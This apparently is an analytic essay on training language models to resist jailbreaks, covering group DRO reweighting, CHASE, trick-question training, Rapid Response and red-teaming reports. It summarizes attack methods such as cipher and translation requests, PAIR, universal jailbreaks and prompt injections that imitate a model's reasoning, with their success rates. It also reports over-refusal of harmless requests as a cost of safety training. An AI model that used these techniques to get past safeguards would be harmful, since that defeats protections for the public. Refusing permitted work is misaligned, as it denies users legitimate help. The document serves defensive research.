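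Raising the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 also cut the success rate of diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%. The final rate is lower than the 32% in the main results, probably because the models in this test were more cautious. They complied with about 40% of the harmless requests on XSTest, compared with 46.4% for the main model.

The choice of prompts mattered at least as much as the number. Training on the 16 least effective of 1,000 generated prompts left the success rate at 61%, worse than training on a single effective one. Picking the 16 most effective is a form of hard-example upweighting that puts all the weight on the hardest 1.6%. The effect looks far larger than the one Gupta and colleagues found when they compared the hardest half of their jailbreaks with a random half. But a random sample would have been a better control than the 16 least effective prompts,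 because a prompt that fails even on an undefended model may hardly be a harmful request.

The safer models again refused more often. On XSTest, compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4% on Llama, the same level as CAT, and from 74.8% to 46.4% on Qwen, eight points below CAT. The size of the drop on Llama is uncertain because *MixAT* reports 98.0% compliance for the original model. The two papers report similar compliance for the model trained with MixAT and GCG strings (47.6% and 45.6%), so that training lowered compliance by about 50 points or about 20, depending on which baseline is right.

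### Which attack data carry over

If coverage is the problem, some attackers should produce more useful training data than others. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing only the source of the attack prompts. They trained an attacker by reinforcement learning without showing it any jailbreaks, collected about 800 of its successful prompt rewrites and trained a Llama 3.1 model to refuse them. They trained a control model the same way on prompts from PAIR, an existing attack in which a language model revises its prompts after each refusal.

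They then ran five attacks, including PAIR and translation, on two sets of 100 requests. They scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a convincing and specific harmful answer. The average score fell by 43% after training on the new attacker's prompts and by 29% after training on the PAIR prompts, which served as the control. Since PAIR was also one of the five test attacks, the average favours the control, which makes the difference more convincing.

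Both models trained on prompts collected beforehand, so the gap comes from what the prompts covered, not from an attacker that adapts during training. Adaptation seems to help too. When the team repeated the whole cycle, the reduction reached 76% by the third round.

The averages again hide some failures. On one of the two sets, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115, and the refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%. Under PAIR, the model refused just 11% of that set, the same as before training, and the score fell only because the answers became less convincing or specific.

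The defender refused none of 100 everyday requests but complied with only 44.4% of the harmless requests on XSTest. It answered two of 25 questions about violence in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues link this to the attacker's heavy use of fictional settings and regard the refusals as partly desirable, though a novelist using the model would probably find them unhelpful.

Training may not always need broad attack data. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) leaves a model's parameters unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken some of its attention heads, the components that relate each word to earlier ones. It used 120 training examples, half of them harmless and the rest covering three kinds of harmful input. The tests covered nine kinds, six of which were not in the training data. On the OpenChat model, the share of harmful prompts rejected rose from 43.2%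 to 97.4%, while over-refusal rose from 4.0% to 7.6%.

Fine-tuning all the parameters on the same 120 examples gave 99.6% rejection and 96.4% over-refusal, so the choice of which parameters to train can matter as much as the data. The 97.4% rejection rate combines all nine attacks, though, and about 56 of the 2,115 prompts still worked. If each attack had the same number of prompts, all 56 could come from one attack, which would then have a 24% success rate.

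### Trick questions as preparation for jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues tried to widen generalization using data with hardly any harmful requests. They trained models on 72,000 trick questions based on posts from a Chinese online forum. One question of this type is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car needs to be there.

During training, the model answers each question. A frozen copy of the model receives the same question plus a hint about the trap, and training moves the model's token probabilities toward the copy's. Safety training that uses no jailbreak examples can then follow. The table gives the share of unsafe or controversial answers on WildJailbreak.

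| Model | Original | Trick questions only | Safety training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 83% | 72% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 82% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77% | 47% | 65% | 41% |

On all three models, training on trick questions alone reduced problematic answers to these disguised requests more than safety training alone did. Adding trick questions before safety training lowered the rate of problematic answers in all nine pairings of three models with three jailbreak benchmarks, by an average of 12 percentage points. Refusals of harmless questions rose by two points or less. The best model still gave a problematic answer to 41% of the prompts.

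The trick questions don't seem to have made the models better at recognizing disguised requests. In the models' written reasoning, the share of cases in which they correctly identified the hidden request changed by two points or less. The share in which they followed a safety rule before beginning to plan a harmful answer rose by 14 to 16 points. The models apparently became more likely to act on a danger they had already noticed.

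Wang and colleagues also offer a simplified theory of when such training should carry over. It limits how far a disguise can shift the model's internal representation of a request:

average shift ≤ ρ × (*A* × cos α + *L* × sin α).

Here ρ is the typical size of the change in surface features, such as wording and framing. The angle α is 0° if the trick questions varied the same features and 90° if they varied none of them. *A* shrinks as the model gets better at the trick questions. *L* is the model's sensitivity to features those questions never varied, and the training doesn't control it. If ρ and *L* are 1 and *A* is 0.1, the limit is 0.10 at 0°, 0.59 at 30° and 1 at 90°. Wang and colleagues didn't measure α for any real jailbreak, so the theory explains the results but doesn't predict them.

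The formula does leave some room for reweighting, because *A* is larger when the data cover a feature thinly. Of the trick questions, 33% involve ambiguous wording and only 1% involve quantities or units. If only the questions about quantities or units varied the most thinly covered feature, weighting all eleven question types equally would cut *A* by almost two thirds, other things being equal.

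The experiment has several weaknesses. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, left in 681 questions on safety-related subjects, and did not train a control on 72,000 ordinary questions in the same way. The benefit was also smaller with a stronger safety method, which takes some of its training prompts from WildJailbreak. On the smaller Qwen model, that method's rate on WildJailbreak was 2.25% without trick questions and 2.00% with them. Across the nine comparisons, the trick questions lowered the average rate from 17.4% to 15.1% but made two results worse. When a developer has relevant safety data, the data seem to help more than a general habit of caution.

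### Which gaps reweighting could reach

Past-tense requests and diffusion prompts exposed gaps in the training data. R2D2, which was trained against GCG strings, remained vulnerable to past-tense requests, and models trained with continuous attacks remained vulnerable to diffusion prompts. Training on examples of the right kind greatly reduced both failures. A continuous attack removed the weakness to random spelling changes and 1,600 varied prompts didn't, so that weakness stems more from the attack used in training than from the data. Still, a developer might also be able to fix it with data, since anyone can generate random spelling changes, but Hu and colleagues didn't try this.

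Reweighting helps when a group is in the training data but has too little weight, like the past-tense refusals at 2% of the data. It could also keep a model from getting worse on a group. The CHASE model refused 92% of one set of translated requests before training, and that rate fell by 15 points while it learned to refuse other things. If the training set had included a few translated requests, group DRO would have given them more weight as their loss rose. A group for harmless requests about games and stories might also have prevented many of the unnecessary refusals.

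The most favourable evidence for reweighting comes from WARDEN, the method of Zhang and colleagues. Adding weights to CAPO on Mistral halved the number of successful GCG attacks, even though the training attack changed only the embeddings of plain requests. Reweighting can therefore strengthen a model against an attack that training left out, at least when the training already includes an attacker. The overall gain in safety is harder to judge because the study does not report an any-attack rate. Its results on direct requests imply that this rate was at least 67.5% without the weights and at least 32.5% with them, so the improvement could be large or almost zero.

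## What red teams find that training data does not contain

Attackers can study a finished defence and design attacks around its weak points. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had shown rates near zero in their original tests. A model trained with group DRO could look just as strong on its training groups and fail in the same way.

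### Why known groups cannot reveal a missing one

If the training data has no examples of a kind of request, group distributionally robust training can't compute a loss for it. Suppose the losses on direct requests, role-plays and translations have fallen to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. These losses would be the same whether the model refused every request written in cipher or answered every one. A held-out test set drawn from the same groups has the same gap, and so does a catch-all group labelled "other", because it can contain only requests that somebody collected.

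Testing a model against known attacks can miss failures that a search for new attacks finds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and found no material regressions. The company also tried systematic variations of established attacks, and none produced a working exploit on a cybersecurity benchmark. But its searches for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company then added mitigations.

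These jailbreaks would probably have been harder for outsiders to find, because much of the internal red teaming drew on the model's private reasoning and the company's safeguard policies. Four outside firms, which had less access but could see which safeguard blocked an attempt, found no jailbreak that both got past the policies and left the model's skills intact. One measured part of the internal search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or 23 years on a single GPU, counting only the model under attack.

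A developer who drops red teaming loses this measurement as well as the training data. Even a weakness that testers know how to look for can return unnoticed. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, reports an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its benchmarks covers evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the benchmark, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

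SecureBio reported the problem four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The same benchmark was used to find the problem and confirm the repair, so the result doesn't show how the new variant handles other requests of this kind. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. The weakness still matters because a jailbreak could get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can disable them for trusted users.

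### How findings return to training

OpenAI feeds at least some of its red-team findings back into training. *GPT-Red* reports that an early version of the automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injection, which imitates the model's own private reasoning. These attacks succeeded at rates as high as 95% or more on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained using a series of such attackers. The models also differ in other ways, so training with the attackers may not explain the whole drop.

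Resistance to one kind of attack may not extend to another. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it did badly on a fixed set of jailbreaks that OpenAI assembled for GPT-6 Astra.

| Refusal rate on fixed jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
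| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The gap between the two models is larger than the real improvement, because the attackers wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra's own rates are more informative. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that supplied none of Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that adapted over several turns, which is a harder test than any fixed set of prompts.

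Fixing one jailbreak can leave similar ones working. Before and around the release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. When people report jailbreaks, OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests them. According to the security vendor Penligent, the GPT-5.6 system card says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

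Anthropic also reports internal and external red teaming for the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with changes in attackers' behaviour.

None of these accounts mentions group DRO, but this is weak evidence about what the companies do, since system cards seldom describe training methods in detail. OpenAI attributes Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly to "new robustness safety training techniques", which could include reweighting. It also says it improved training on the biology requests where earlier models had misjudged whether to refuse or answer. A developer could do that by adding examples, giving existing ones more weight, or both.

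### A thousand variants of one jailbreak

Red teams often find a single working prompt, which is too little to train on. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much protection a developer can get from one example. The defence was a guard classifier, so the chat model's refusal training stayed the same.

Peng and colleagues used six jailbreak strategies. For each one, they gave a language model one successful attack, and the model summarized how it worked and wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the classifier on the imitations and on ordinary harmless queries.

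Averaged over three chat models, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies that the classifier had not seen. For example, one strategy encoded requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes, and its altered version used Morse code. The altered versions still belonged to the six known strategies, so these figures don't measure how the classifier would handle a seventh.

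One comparison comes close to separating the effect of new examples from that of extra weight. When Peng and colleagues generated no imitations of the observed attacks, they repeated those attacks until the training set was just as large, which is like giving each attack roughly 1,000 times its normal weight. The average attack success rate was 12% with repetition and about 1.3% with the full set of imitations.

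The published reductions imply that about 38% of attacks succeeded without a defence, if that rate was similar on both kinds of test. By that rough estimate, giving extra weight to a single example per strategy stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks, and adding new examples stopped about nine tenths of the rest. The new examples came from a model that imitated known attacks and never searched for the classifier's weaknesses. The comparison therefore suggests that varied data works better than repetition, but it doesn't show that training needs a live attacker.

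The classifier refused few additional harmless queries. However, the test queries came from the same collection as its harmless training data and were ordinary rather than alarming-sounding. Peng and colleagues also assumed the developer could detect a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate when one harmful answer could cause serious damage, and that attackers who know how the defence works may design attacks to evade it.

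### Turning a finding into a protected group

The same approach could supply groups for refusal training. No published study seems to have tried the whole process with group DRO, but the steps are easy to follow. Suppose a red teamer gets a harmful answer by writing a request in cipher.

Someone first has to decide what this prompt is an example of. Training on a group of only Caesar ciphers might not help with Morse code. A group for "unusual text" might combine 20 ciphers that have a loss of 3.0 with 80 translations that have a loss of 0.1, and its mean loss of 0.68 would obscure the high loss on the ciphers. The answers also need careful labels. In some of SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. A judge might label such an answer safe, but SecureBio points out that the same help could work for the dangerous sequence.

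The developer then generates harmful variants across many categories and pairs them with refusals. The developer should also include harmless variants, such as a request for a cake recipe in cipher, to limit over-refusal.

Some variants have to stay out of training for the retest. Splitting them at random would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, making the test too easy. Holding back a whole method is better, as Peng and colleagues did with Morse code and OpenAI did with one of its attackers.

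Suppose the developer adds 20 harmful cipher prompts to the earlier data set of 900 direct requests, 90 role-plays and 10 translations. The next table shows one group DRO update from equal weights, with a step size of 1, and leaves out the harmless groups for simplicity. It then skips to a point where the model has learned to refuse ciphers but has become worse at refusing translations, and shows three more updates from the same weights.

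| Type of request | Loss at first | Weight after one update | Loss later | Weight after three more updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Role-play | 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | 1% |
| Translated | 0.2 | 5% | 1.5 | 74% |
| Cipher | 3.0 | 85% | 0.2 | 24% |

Group distributionally robust training puts more weight on the ciphers while the model is failing on them, then shifts weight back to the translations once the model starts to forget them. Under average-loss training, the increased loss on translations would raise the mean by only 0.013, which a developer could easily overlook.

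The early GPT-6.2 Astra variant suggests that leading models can lose a refusal almost completely. If similar requests had formed a group in training, a fall in refusals from 100% to 2% should have produced a high loss, and group DRO would have given that group more weight before any outside tester saw the model. OpenAI would have needed its own examples for the group, because training on SecureBio's benchmark would have ruined it as an independent test.

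Adaptive weights may add less when the developer generates the variants, because the developer can make the same number of variants for each strategy, as Peng and colleagues did. This balances the groups, which may give much of the benefit, as it did on Sagawa and colleagues' image tasks. The weights would matter more after years of red teaming, when a developer might have hundreds of groups and only a few would need work at any time.

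Retesting has to include harmless requests as well as the new group, the old groups and a fresh search for jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests, unsafe answers to severe biological requests fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with GPT-6 Astra, but refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In SecureBio's tests of the models with their safeguards, refusals of hazardous requests rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, but the share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%.

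Developers sometimes correct such errors only after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced how often the system handed biology queries to a less capable model by about 85%. Many of the affected queries had been everyday questions about health and education. Before release, a retest that included such questions could have measured how often the system handed them off.

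### What reweighting contributes

Within this loop, reweighting the groups adds little to training time. By contrast, *GPT-Red* reports that training OpenAI's attacker took compute on the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs. At that scale, compute is a stronger argument against training an attacker than it was in the case of Self-RedTeam.

Reweighting is also easier to repeat. A developer can keep the same groups from one model to the next and see which groups the new model handles worse. An attacker that learns during training writes different prompts each time, so a change in its success rate could come from the attacker or the model. Fixed groups work well as a record of past failures, like OpenAI's replayed jailbreaks. But group DRO acts on a failure during training, while a replay only detects it afterwards.

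A developer who relies on reweighting doesn't have to build or guard an attack generator. OpenAI keeps its attack generator, GPT-Red, internal and separate from the models it releases so that outsiders can't use GPT-Red's skills. A small company could avoid that risk by forming its training groups from jailbreaks that others have found.

Relying on human red teamers alone would probably miss more attacks, at least of some kinds. In OpenAI's replication of a prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Those scenarios had set goals, which suits an automated search. If a company waits for jailbreaks to be published, attackers can read about them at the same time and use them until the next round of training is finished.
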